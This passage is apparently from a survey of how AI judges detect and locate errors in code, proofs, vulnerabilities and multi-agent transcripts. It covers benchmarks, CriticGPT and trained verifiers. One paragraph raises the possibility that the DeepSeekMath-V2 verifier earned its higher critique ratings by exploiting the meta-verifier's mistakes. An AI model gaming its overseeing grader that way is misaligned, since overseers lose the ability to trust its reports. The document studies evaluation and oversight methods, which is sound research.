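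*OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares newer systems against 1,505 known review comments. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 23% to 29% of them (its recall) when running on Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max, but its precision was only 7% to 8%. With Claude Opus 4.8, precision rose to 16% and recall fell to 13%. OpenAI's Codex had a precision of 28% and a recall of 5%. The paper's own tool did better overall, with a precision of 25% to 38% and a recall of 12% to 20%. The results differ partly because some systems comment more readily than others. In reviews with several rounds of revision, *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) also found that Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 missed many defects because they flagged so little, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 struck a better balance.

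### Vulnerable functions and vulnerable statements

In security research, *SecVulEval* (Ahmed, Shiri Harzevili et al., 2025) compares detection and localization more directly. It uses functions from C and C++ programs, some with a known vulnerability and some without. A judge decides whether each function is vulnerable and, if so, which statements are at fault and why. The researchers checked the answers for 300 functions by hand.

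Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with an F1 of 54% for functions and 24% for statements. The 30-point difference looks like a large detection-localization gap. But about 120 of the 300 functions were vulnerable, so a judge that flagged everything would have had a function F1 of about 57%, higher than Claude's. The published scores can be turned back into approximate counts, which give a clearer picture:

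| | Vulnerable functions flagged | Sound functions flagged | Right statement and reason | Right statement and reason, if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 69% | 28% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 70% | 26% | 36% |
| Codestral 22B | 46% | 34% | 13% | 27% |

The third column is lower than the published statement recall (53% for Claude), which seems to leave out functions that the model flagged for the wrong reason. The third column counts those functions as misses. Claude flagged 90 of the 119 vulnerable functions and correctly explained 33.

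This makes the gap 48 points. But Claude flagged sound functions almost as often as vulnerable ones, so for most of the other 57 functions it probably reported a nonexistent fault in code that happened to have a real one, rather than detecting the real one and failing to locate it. GPT-4.1, for example, warned that a pointer might be null although the code had checked for that a few lines earlier.

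Ahmed and colleagues also scored locations generously, accepting the statement where the damage occurs in place of the one that causes it and allowing up to two unrelated statements. In the shop example, a judge could name either function, as long as its explanation was right.

#### The right function but a different bug

Even a correct location doesn't prove that the judge found the intended fault. *ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a function that requests memory. If the requested size is zero, a helper function in another file returns a null pointer, and the program may crash when it later uses that pointer. The same function has a second weakness, because another variable used on the same line as the pointer may also be null. A judge that reported only the second weakness could name the right function, line and type of vulnerability and still miss the intended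 fault.

ChainVul therefore describes each of its 1,000 vulnerabilities as a chain, recording where the dangerous value originates, how it travels and where it does harm. A report counts only if it cites every essential statement and satisfies the conditions that link them. To test this rule, people checked 100 reports from each of four models. Counting any report as a success would have given credit for something other than the intended vulnerability in 42% of GPT-5.5's reports and 65% of Qwen3.5-27B's. The stricter rule, with GPT-5.5 as the scorer, agreed with people on 78% of GPT-5.5's reports and 73% of Qwen3.5-27B's. This is a clear improvement, but it still misjudges about one report in four.

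The agents in this study could search a whole code repository, and they were good at finding the relevant code. They had read 96% of the key statements for the vulnerabilities they detected, and 87% for those they missed. So when they missed a vulnerability, it was usually because they didn't recognize the fault in code they had read. A judge that fails this way gets both the verdict and the location wrong.

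### What a failing test adds

Because a program can be run, a failing test can replace the judge's verdict. If the program crashes when a test puts a discontinued product through the shop's checkout, the developers know there is a fault, provided the test is sound. The error message will point to the multiplication in the checkout function, where the crash happened, but not to the change in the price function that caused it.

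Developers can get closer to the cause by running many tests and recording which lines each one executes. Lines that run mostly in failing tests are more suspicious. A common formula for this, called Ochiai, is

suspicion = failing tests that run the line / √(all failing tests × all tests that run the line).

Suppose the shop has ten tests and two of them fail. Both failing tests run the new line in the price function, and so does one passing test, which only displays a discontinued product. The new line scores 2 / √(2 × 3) = 0.82. The multiplication runs in both failing tests and in six passing ones, so it scores 2 / √(2 × 8) = 0.50. The formula ranks the new line, which caused the crash, above the multiplication, where the crash happened, using only the test results and which lines each test ran.

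The ranking can't distinguish between lines that always run together or score a line that is missing. If the developers think the real mistake is a missing check in the checkout function, the ranking can only lead them to nearby code.

A test also lets developers check a guess by changing the suspected line and rerunning the test. If they have older versions of the program, they can use the binary search described earlier to find the change that first made the test fail. But if the test passes after a line is changed, that doesn't prove the line was to blame. The shop's test would pass if the price function returned the last known price, or if checkout removed discontinued products from the basket, so which function is faulty depends on what the developers want the program to do.

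An AI judge that receives a failing test doesn't have to detect the error, so its score measures only localization. The same is true of most evaluations on agent transcripts, which start from a run that has already failed.

### The decisive step in a failed run

Suppose someone asks a team of AI agents for the cheapest July flight to Lisbon. At step 2, the planning agent tells the browsing agent to search in June, which it does competently in steps 3 to 8. At step 9, an agent assigned to check the result against the request approves it, and at step 10 the team reports the June price. Step 2 caused the failure, and step 10 is what *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the "final failure symptom".

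Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error by asking what would have happened otherwise. Let τ be the transcript, with Z(τ) = 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the transcript that would result if the agent had acted correctly at step t and the later steps had adapted. Step t is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0.

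More than one step can meet this condition. The team would have succeeded if the planner had asked for July, or if the checker had noticed the wrong month and sent the browser back. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest such step, which here is step 2.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule. It picks the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, and if a later agent was responsible for catching a mistake, it picks the step where that agent failed to do so. By that rule, the decisive step is step 9. A judge could therefore analyze the failure correctly, answer "step 2", and be marked right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

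As in mathematical solutions, an early mistake can look harmless until a later step exposes it. Chen and colleagues found that early errors were especially hard to locate in Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several specialists. Their judge identified the right step for 8% of decisive errors in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last third. But in the other two systems they tested, accuracy was about the same wherever the error occurred.

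### Naming the agent and naming the step

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which a judge has to name both the responsible agent and the decisive step. Some runs come from teams that a program assembled automatically, with at most ten steps each. The others come from Magentic-One and have up to 130. GPT-4o either read the whole transcript at once or went through it step by step and stopped at the first mistake. These are its results when it also knew the correct final answer:

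| | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatically assembled teams** | | |
| Whole transcript | 54.3% | 12.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 25.5% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| **Magentic-One** | | |
| Whole transcript | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% |

The study's best-known figures, 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% in identifying the step, are averages that include runs where the judge wasn't given the correct answer. No single method achieved both figures, since the first comes from reading the whole transcript at once and the second from going through it step by step.

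When GPT-4o read whole transcripts of Magentic-One runs, it identified the responsible agent fairly well but the step where the error occurred barely better than chance. Its chance-corrected scores, neither of which measures detection, were 0.49 for agents and 0.01 for steps. One agent may act many times in a run, so a judge can name the right agent and the wrong step. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), the two scores need not rise and fall together. A judge could also get many agents right just by blaming the web-browsing agent, which made more of the decisive errors in Magentic-One than any other agent.

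On the Magentic-One runs, the whole-transcript method identified the exact step only 4% of the time on average, but it came within five steps 43% of the time. In a short run, though, that 11-step window can cover most of the transcript. On the longest runs, with more than 90 steps, exact accuracy was close to zero for every method.

Reasoning models from that period did little better. When going through the Magentic-One runs step by step, OpenAI's o1 identified the right step in 14% of them and DeepSeek-R1 in 7%.

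#### Transcripts with the missing information restored

Part of the difficulty came from the transcripts in Who&When, which record what each agent wrote but not everything it had read. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed from such a record. For example, if the browsing agent searches in June, a judge has to see the instruction it received to know whether the planner or the browsing agent made the mistake.

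The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs from three systems, with each agent's full input, its configuration and the design of the system. A judge that could look things up in these records named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the system information, the same method scored only 54% and 17%. These results appear to come from GPT-4o, the main model in the Who&When study, so they show how much accuracy depends on the evidence the judge is given, as well as the model.

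Knowing the correct final answer helped less. Without it, accuracy fell from 65.9% to 59.1% for agents and from 30.3% to 26.1% for steps. Letting the judge rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy to 33.3%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the stronger models that Chen and colleagues compared, but neither study tested a model as recent as GPT-5.5. Current models may be considerably better at locating faults, given how much the first reasoning models improved at locating errors in mathematical steps.

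### Runs with many errors

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) had the judge look for multiple errors in each agent run, not just the one that caused a failure. Annotators marked 841 errors in 148 runs and recorded the step and type of each, such as choosing the wrong tool or misreading its output. Most of the runs are attempts at GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and other tools, and the rest are attempts to fix bugs from SWE-Bench. The annotators and the judges also rated each run overall on qualities such as reliability and planning.

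The table gives results for GAIA. The third column counts an error only if the judge gets both its step and its type right. The last column gives the correlation between the judge's overall ratings and the annotators'.

| | Location accuracy | F1 for error type | Step and type both right | Correlation of overall ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.6% | 0.39 | 18.3% | 0.46 |
| o3 | 53.5% | 0.30 | 9.2% | 0.45 |
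| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.4% | 0.25 | 4.7% | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7% | 0.22 | 2.8% | 0.41 |

Claude's ratings matched the annotators' most closely, but its location accuracy was less than half that of Gemini or o3. GPT-4.1 rated runs almost as well as Claude and located very few errors. Judges seem able to rate a run from a general impression, without working out which steps went wrong. But rating a run is different from deciding whether it contains an error, and TRAIL reveals little about the latter because the annotators found errors in all but four of the runs.

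Gemini's location accuracy fell to 23.8% on the SWE-Bench runs, and it got both the step and the type right for only 5.0% of errors. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes these runs as markedly longer, with more tool calls per task. The runs exceeded the input limits of o3 and Claude, so neither model could process them. These scores and limits are for models from early 2025.

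### Code and transcripts compared

On average, a pull request in SWR-Bench adds about 118 lines and removes 64 across six or seven files. A GAIA run in TRAIL has only about eight steps, so a judge has fewer places to choose from. But the average run is 287,000 tokens long, or roughly 35,000 per step, partly because the log repeats earlier material. The code needed to understand a ChainVul vulnerability has a median length of 2,200 tokens. Naming a step in a transcript may therefore take much more reading than naming a line of code, yet locate the error less precisely.

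Faults spread differently in code and in agent transcripts. In code, a bad value passes from one function to another, and a programmer can trace it back. Rerunning the same test should produce the same crash. In a transcript, an early mistake affects what later agents decide to do, and they may add mistakes of their own or repair the first one. Rerunning the agents may produce a different transcript even if nobody corrects anything, so one successful rerun after correcting a step is weak evidence that the step was decisive.

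The labels for code usually come from fixes that developers made for their own purposes. A fix is good evidence that the code had a fault, but less reliable evidence of where the fault was. In 60% of ChainVul's cases, understanding the vulnerability required reading code that the fix had not changed. Review comments are more subjective, and the two annotators who checked each pull request for SWR-Bench had an agreement of 0.66 (kappa).

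For transcripts, people have to decide where the failure began. TraceElephant's annotators initially agreed more on which agent was responsible (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72) than on which step was (0.64), and AI judges also find the step harder to identify. Who&When's three experts spent 84 hours on its 184 runs and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. They worked from the logs, so each label is their prediction of what would have happened if one agent had acted differently.

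## Whether a critique names the real fault

A judge can correctly call a piece of work flawed and then object to something that isn't wrong with it. Take this short proof that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 whenever n is odd:

> Step 1. Since n is odd, n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k.
>
> Step 2. So n² − 1 = 4k² + 4k = 4k(k + 1).
>
> Step 3. Since k is even, 4k(k + 1) is divisible by 8.

The claim is true, but step 3 is wrong, because k is 1 when n is 3. A correct step 3 would say that either k or k + 1 must be even. A critique can combine a right or wrong verdict with a real or invented fault:

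| | Real fault | Invented fault |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | "Flawed. Step 3 assumes that k is even, but k can be odd." | "Flawed. Step 2 should give 4k² + 2k." |
| Wrong verdict | "Sound. Step 3 ignores odd k, but the claim is true anyway." | About the corrected proof: "Flawed. Step 2 should give 4k² + 2k." |

Both critiques in the top row get full marks on a test that scores only verdicts. But an author who followed the critique of step 2 would make a correct step wrong and leave the mistake in place.

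Judges sometimes name a real fault and still give the wrong verdict. In Mahmud's hardware tests, Gemma 4 31B called a module correct, then explained that it was buggy and computed the opposite of what the specification required. Models contradicted their verdicts in 15 responses. The models judged all 15 cases correctly when prompted to give the explanation before the verdict.

A judge can also reject sound work over a real but harmless fault. *LemmaBench* (2026) describes a proof that Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted and GPT-5 rejected. GPT-5 objected to an unjustified clause that the proof never used, while acknowledging in its critique that the main argument was correct. A careful referee might ask the author to delete the clause, but would be unlikely to reject the proof over it.

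The instructions can also affect whether a grader deducts points for a fault. In one case from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a person gave a proof 2 points out of 7. An AI grader without a marking scheme averaged 1.94 over 16 attempts and identified steps that the proof had not justified. The grader gave 7 every time when it had a marking scheme that awarded points for proving the property those steps were meant to establish.

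### Discrimination and critique

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, made the first systematic measurement of whether models can explain the flaws they detect. Their main task was to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They compared three abilities:

- **Generation** is writing an answer.
- **Discrimination** is saying whether an answer contains a flaw.
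- **Critique** is describing a flaw in words.

The researchers trained each model on all three tasks together, so any information it could use to discriminate should also have been available when it wrote a critique.

A yes-or-no verdict and a written criticism have no common scale. The researchers therefore measured how well each one could be used to pick the better of two answers:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
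2. For discrimination, the model estimates the probability that each answer is flawed, and the researchers keep the answer with the lower probability.
3. For critique, the model criticizes both answers. A person judges whether each criticism is valid and how serious it is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious flaw.
4. People rate the quality of the answers that each method kept.

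The gap between discrimination and critique is how much better the answers chosen by discrimination are than those chosen by critique. One measure of quality is how often the chosen answer beats a random pick from the same pair. A perfect chooser would score 75%, because the random pick is the same answer half the time, and a tie counts as half a win. If discrimination scored 65% and critique 60%, the gap would be 5 points.

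On summaries, selecting answers by discrimination worked better than selecting them by critique. The gap stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability, with no clear sign that critique was catching up. However, larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own answers, which were harder to criticize.

The results differed on simpler tasks where a program could check the answers. The gap was positive for 3-SAT, which involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions. On most of these tasks the gap seemed to fall as models got larger, but on RACE it rose.

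A negative gap, which means that a model can describe flaws better than it can detect them, can arise partly because the measurement favors critique. The model can suggest a flaw it has little confidence in, and the person or program checking the critique will discard the suggestion if it is wrong. Discrimination is measured without this check. If critique had been measured without it too, the gap on summaries might have been larger.

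Saunders and colleagues took the positive gap as a sign that models detect flaws that they can't or don't put into words. They also mention a less interesting explanation, which is that a model might recognize the style of a writer whose summaries are often flawed and predict that this one is flawed too, without having found a particular fault to report.

The critiques still helped people find flaws. The researchers had labelers write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Other labelers found that flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time when they could see eight critiques from the model. The summaries' writers considered about the same share of these labelers' objections valid in both cases (73% without critiques and 71% with them).

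### CriticGPT

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 trained to review code. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs and describe them. Each contractor then compared several critiques of the altered program, rating how helpful each was overall and whether it named the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, invented bugs or raised trivial complaints. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

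Contractors agreed more about critiques when they had a description of a known bug. Knowing about the bug made it easier to recognize a critique that had found it. Without that knowledge, they might struggle to check an obscure claim about the code. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automated tests.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. By a rough extrapolation, matching CriticGPT's catch rate just by making the model larger would have taken about 30 times as much pre-training compute.

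On natural bugs, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time, but OpenAI has given conflicting accounts of what those critiques were compared with. The abstract of the CriticGPT paper says they were compared with critiques by people, while *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) says they were compared with critiques by ChatGPT.

#### More real faults, more invented ones

A critic that makes more comments is more likely to mention the real bug and also more likely to invent one. Suppose a program has a single bug, and a critic's first two comments mention it 60% of the time. Four more comments might raise that to 75%, but nearly all of the extra comments would be about something else.

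McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search. They made the model quote a passage from the program and comment on it, then repeated this to build up 28 candidate critiques. They chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

A larger modifier favours longer critiques, which find more real problems but also include more false ones. The researchers didn't know which balance would be best for training. The search also makes the model choose a passage before describing what is wrong there, which could lead it to make up a fault. The reward model then has to filter out the bad comments.

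#### People working with the critic

In another experiment, contractors started with CriticGPT's critique and could keep, edit or delete its comments or add their own. They often deleted comments and less often added them. The resulting critiques covered more of the serious problems than critiques people wrote alone. They were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though still more than people working alone produced. The contractors therefore seem to have helped mainly by removing bad comments.

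OpenAI reports that trainers sometimes mislabeled answers after seeing a bug that the AI critic had invented. Even so, a second trainer preferred critiques written by a person with the AI's help to those written by a person alone more than 60% of the time.

The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second reviewer checked "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The critic clearly helped find overlooked faults, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem.

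### Training a verifier to name real faults

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. A complete proof gets 1, a generally sound one with small errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0. Mathematical experts scored a set of AI-written proofs on the same scale, and the verifier's first reward was

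reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|),

where format is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose an expert gives the proof about odd numbers a score of 0. A verifier that also gives it 0 earns the full reward whether it identifies the real error in step 3 or invents an algebra mistake in step 2, so the reward does not discourage invented errors.

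The researchers fixed this in three steps:

1. Experts read the verifier's critiques and rated each one 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the faults existed and justified the score.
2. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to give the same kind of rating.
3. They trained the verifier again, multiplying its reward by the meta-verifier's rating:

reward = format × score accuracy × rating of the critique.

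The reward multiplies the terms, so a verifier that gives the correct score still gets nothing if its critique is rated 0. If the meta-verifier judges correctly, the verifier now gets 1 for identifying step 3 as the error and 0 for identifying step 2.

On held-out proofs, the average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. This suggests training can improve a judge's stated reasons without improving its verdicts. However, the meta-verifier produced these ratings, and the verifier had been trained to earn high ratings from it, so some of the improvement may come from critiques that exploit the meta-verifier's mistakes. The average also covers proofs at every score level, including sound ones with no fault to name, so 0.96 isn't the share of rejected proofs for which the verifier named the real fault.

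#### Checking many critiques

The meta-verifier also lets the team label new proofs by running the verifier many times. Suppose each run has a 30% chance of finding a subtle mistake. If the runs are independent, eight runs have a 94% chance of finding it at least once. But if each run also has a 10% chance of reporting a fault in a sound proof, eight runs will produce at least one false objection to 57% of sound proofs.

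To remove those false objections, the meta-verifier assesses each critique several times, and a critique stands only if most assessments confirm it. The proof then gets the lowest score any critique gave it, if enough critiques with that score stand. If no critique reports a confirmed fault, the proof gets a score of 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to an expert.

This process replaced human labeling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. The process depends on a stated fault being easier to check than to find. That is true of the fault in the proof about odd numbers, because trying n = 3 shows that k can be odd. It may be less true of a claim that a long proof omits something, because the meta-verifier would have to search the whole proof to confirm the omission.

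### How often right verdicts have wrong reasons

Mahmud's study gives the most direct figures. Twelve models reviewed 114 buggy hardware modules, most containing natural errors made by AI code generators, and correctly flagged them 1,309 times in total. The explanation named the real defect in 94% of those cases, as judged by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Gemini 3.1 Pro settling disagreements.

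| | Buggy modules flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Correct modules rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 99% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 97% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96% | 96% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74% | 41% | 41% |

The first three models almost always had the right reason when they flagged a buggy module. Llama 3.3 70B gave a wrong or vague reason in nearly half of its correct verdicts. It also rejected many correct modules, so some of its successes probably came from a tendency to reject modules in general. Stronger models also sometimes reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with a faulty reset, but they blamed a legal piece of code and never mentioned the reset.

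The 94% could be a little too high. A person checked all 50 explanations that the AI judges had labeled as invented faults and confirmed 48, but that check couldn't catch invented faults that the judges had accepted as real. Both judges also favored models from their own company. The modules were short, at 6 to 134 lines, which makes the real defect easier to find.

#### Estimating lucky rejections

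How often a judge rejects true claims gives a rough idea of how often it rejects false ones by luck. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on claims about scientific charts. In some of the false claims, the most prominent part was true and the error was in a less obvious part. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 83% of these, but it also rejected 47% of the true claims.

The model therefore accepted 17% of the false claims and 53% of the true ones. Correcting for false alarms, as with the *C2-Faith* results, suggests that it found the real error in about 68% of the false claims (1 − 0.17 / 0.53). It rejected 83% of them, so the remaining 15 points, or about 18% of its correct rejections, would be based only on invented faults. This is only an estimate, since Liu and colleagues didn't measure it directly and the model may reject claims more often when they are hard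 to check.

#### Critiques of agents and arguments

AI judges seem to have more trouble explaining mistakes by agents. In *Counsel* (2026), people sorted judges' critiques into those that were "spot on", those that had the right location but poor reasoning, and those that should not have flagged anything. For Qwen3, 43% were spot on in data-analysis tasks and 63% in customer-service tasks, compared with 60% and 58% for GPT-OSS-120B. Unlike Mahmud's 94%, these are shares of all critiques, including those of steps that were fine. GPT-OSS-120B wrote better critiques when it used more reasoning.

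*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) scored models' verdicts separately from the errors they identified, in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and other subjects. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o gave about as many correct verdicts as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but was worse at identifying the first error.

In one test, readers see a program and an argument that gives the right verdict on whether the program works but misidentifies its errors. They have to notice the problem with the argument. The best of eight models, which included o3 and Claude Opus 4, found it in 40% of these arguments, and human experts found it in 26%. On the broader set of flawed arguments, which also included ones with the wrong verdict, the figures were 77% and 60%. A wrong verdict seems to alert readers to a problem, so they miss more bad arguments when the verdict is right. The experts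 may also have scored low because the intended problem was sometimes ambiguous.

#### Deciding whether a reason is right

These rates depend on what researchers count as naming the fault. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judges notice that an answer relies on a document that has since been replaced. A judge gets credit only if it names the document and says that it was replaced. Calling the problem a content error counts as a miss.

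*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a looser test based on mathematics papers that their authors later corrected. A verifier succeeds if the location it gives matches a corrected passage or lies inside one. If the authors corrected the proof of a theorem, a verifier could get credit for inventing a fault in a sound line of that proof.

A judge can invent a fault by making a mistake in its checking. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes critics that worked through a correct program, made an error about what it did and based an objection on that error. Such a critique can look thorough because it shows every step of the check.

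Judges may also apply a rule inconsistently. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 flagged the form of an assumption in one proof but not the same form in another. A researcher could test for this by putting the same feature into several proofs and checking whether the judge flags it every time, since scoring each critique separately wouldn't reveal the inconsistency.

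## Methods that improve localization

A judge's localization score can rise without the judge getting better at locating errors. If a quarter of its answers don't correspond to any place in the text, a better answer format will raise the score. Anything that stops the judge from marking correct passages as errors will raise it too. Both improvements are useful, but neither helps when the judge reads the right passage and marks the wrong step.

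### Separate steps and separate claims

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, a model solves a problem in short steps, each with a single observation, calculation or deduction. If the answer is wrong, the model rereads its solution with the steps numbered and identifies the first wrong one. Software deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues. For comparison, the researchers join the same steps into continuous text and have the model quote the words where the error begins. They test eight open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-OSS families on mathematics, science and common-sense questions.

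When judges quoted the error, 26.9% of the locations were unusable, for example because the quoted words didn't appear in the solution. The rate was 0.8% when judges gave a step number instead. For quotations, it ranged from 5% for Llama 3 70B to 58% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The models cut the solution at or before the first error 65.5% of the time with numbered steps and 47.5% of the time with quotations, almost entirely because quotations produced more unusable answers. Among usable answers, the shares were about 66% with numbered steps and 65% with quotations.

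That comparison may be unfair to numbered steps, because the models may have produced usable quotations mainly on easier solutions. On solutions where both formats worked, the five models with at least 14 billion parameters pointed past the first error 25% of the time with numbered steps and 30% with quotations. The gain in localization is therefore about five points for these larger models, while the three smaller models showed no clear improvement. The reference locations came from three Claude models, which all chose the same step in 68% of cases.

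Better locations helped the models correct themselves. Continuing from a point before the first error was 2.7 times as likely to produce the right answer as continuing from a point after it. When software told the models that an answer was wrong and allowed up to ten corrections, numbered steps raised accuracy over the original answers by 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models fixed 34% more wrong answers with numbered steps than with quotations, partly because an unusable location wasted an attempt. The gains over the original answers somewhat overstate how well the models correct errors, because three of the six test sets were multiple choice, where a model that knows its answer is wrong can try another option.

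When the models had to decide for themselves whether an answer was wrong, the gains mostly disappeared. GPT-OSS-120B still improved by 22 points, but none of the six Llama and Qwen models improved by more than 4 points. For GPT-OSS-120B, going back to the error may not have mattered much. A simpler method, in which the model criticizes its answer and rewrites all of it, scored 2.4 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

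For documents, a similar approach is to split the text into single claims. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won three Nobel Prizes" becomes one claim about her birthplace, one about her birth year and one about her prizes. A judge checks each claim against a source and rejects only the third, because Curie won two. The judge doesn't have to choose a span, but a program has to trace the false claim back to the original words. Splitting can remove context that a claim needs, and it doesn't reveal omissions. False alarms also add up over a long text, as they do when a judge checks each sentence.

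Claim splitting worked badly on the peer reviews that Lin and colleagues altered. RefChecker, a tool that extracts claims and checks them one at a time, did no better than guessing on whole reviews or on single sentences. It was given only retrieved excerpts of each paper, so poor retrieval may be partly to blame. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* reports a small benefit from a related method, though in detection rather than localization. The models wrote up to five questions about the facts and calculations behind a solution, answered each without seeing the solution, and then gave a verdict. They flagged 59% of wrong answers, up from 55%, with the same false alarm rate.

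### Searching with sampled continuations

If the correct answer to a problem is known, a model can test a partial solution by trying to finish it. A program cuts the solution after step t and has the model write k continuations. The estimate of whether the partial solution can still succeed is

c(t) = continuations that reach the correct answer / k.

If at least one continuation succeeds, the program treats the first t steps as correct; otherwise, it treats them as containing an error.

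Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, combined this test with the binary search described earlier. Their algorithm, OmegaPRM, takes a problem, its correct answer and a solution with a wrong answer, and then works as follows:

1. It cuts the solution in half and samples eight continuations of the first half.
2. If any continuation succeeds, it searches the second half. If none does, it searches the first.
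3. It repeats this until the remaining piece is short enough to count as one step.

In one example, a quarter of the continuations succeed after step 4 and half succeed after step 6, but none does after step 7. The algorithm therefore returns step 7.

For a solution with M steps and k continuations per tested step, binary search needs about k log₂ M continuations instead of the kM needed to test every step. With 16 steps and eight continuations per tested step, that is 32 instead of 128. OmegaPRM also stores the continuations and later searches the failed ones for errors. With the same amount of compute, it produced 15 million labelled examples, compared with 200,000 from testing every step. Binary search reduces the continuations needed for a 16-step solution only about fourfold, so most of this 75-fold gain probably comes from reusing continuations.

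Luo and colleagues used the labels to train a process reward model, a judge that scores every step of a solution. They report that their method raised Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 competition problems from 51% to 69.4%. But a plain majority vote among 64 solutions reached 67.2%, so the reward model added only about two points. These results don't measure how well the reward model located errors.

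#### When a model recovers or gives up

Continuations show whether a particular model can still reach the answer, not whether the steps are correct. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *SCAN* that this leads to mistakes in both directions. A weak model may fail even from a sound partial solution, which puts the error too early, while a strong model may notice and repair a wrong step, which puts the error too late. On problems that a model usually solved, the location the search found tended to be slightly after the first error.

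If a weak model can finish a sound partial solution only 10% of the time, all eight of its continuations will fail 43% of the time. If a strong model recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time, at least one of its eight continuations will succeed 83% of the time, and the search will move past the error. Sampling 32 continuations would reduce the first probability to 3% but increase the second to more than 99%. This may be why *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) found that labels from continuations differed substantially from human labels, regardless of the model's capability or the number of continuations.

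According to *Beyond the First Error* (2025), models that check their own reasoning as they write make the problem worse, because they recover from more errors. The paper also reports that labelling nearly a million steps without binary search, using eight continuations per step, took about 23,040 GPU hours, or roughly 83 seconds of GPU time per step.

### Training on step labels

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared three sources of training labels by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each and testing each version on ProcessBench. The last two columns cover the hardest problems.

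| Source of labels | Training solutions | F1, grade-school problems | F1, hardest problems | Errors located | Correct solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 74 | 20 | 12% | 54% |
| AI judge (Qwen2.5-72B) | 860,000 | 61 | 36 | 22% | 95% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68 | 44 | 30% | 86% |

Continuations gave the best labels for easy problems and by far the worst for hard ones. The resulting judge located few errors on the hardest problems and rejected nearly half of the correct solutions. One likely reason is that the model writing the continuations often couldn't solve hard problems, so the labels marked many correct steps as wrong.

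When the researchers used the trained models to choose the best of eight solutions, the ranking reversed, though by small margins. The model trained on continuations did best and the one trained on human labels did worst. A judge can choose solutions well by predicting which final answers are right, without locating the wrong step.

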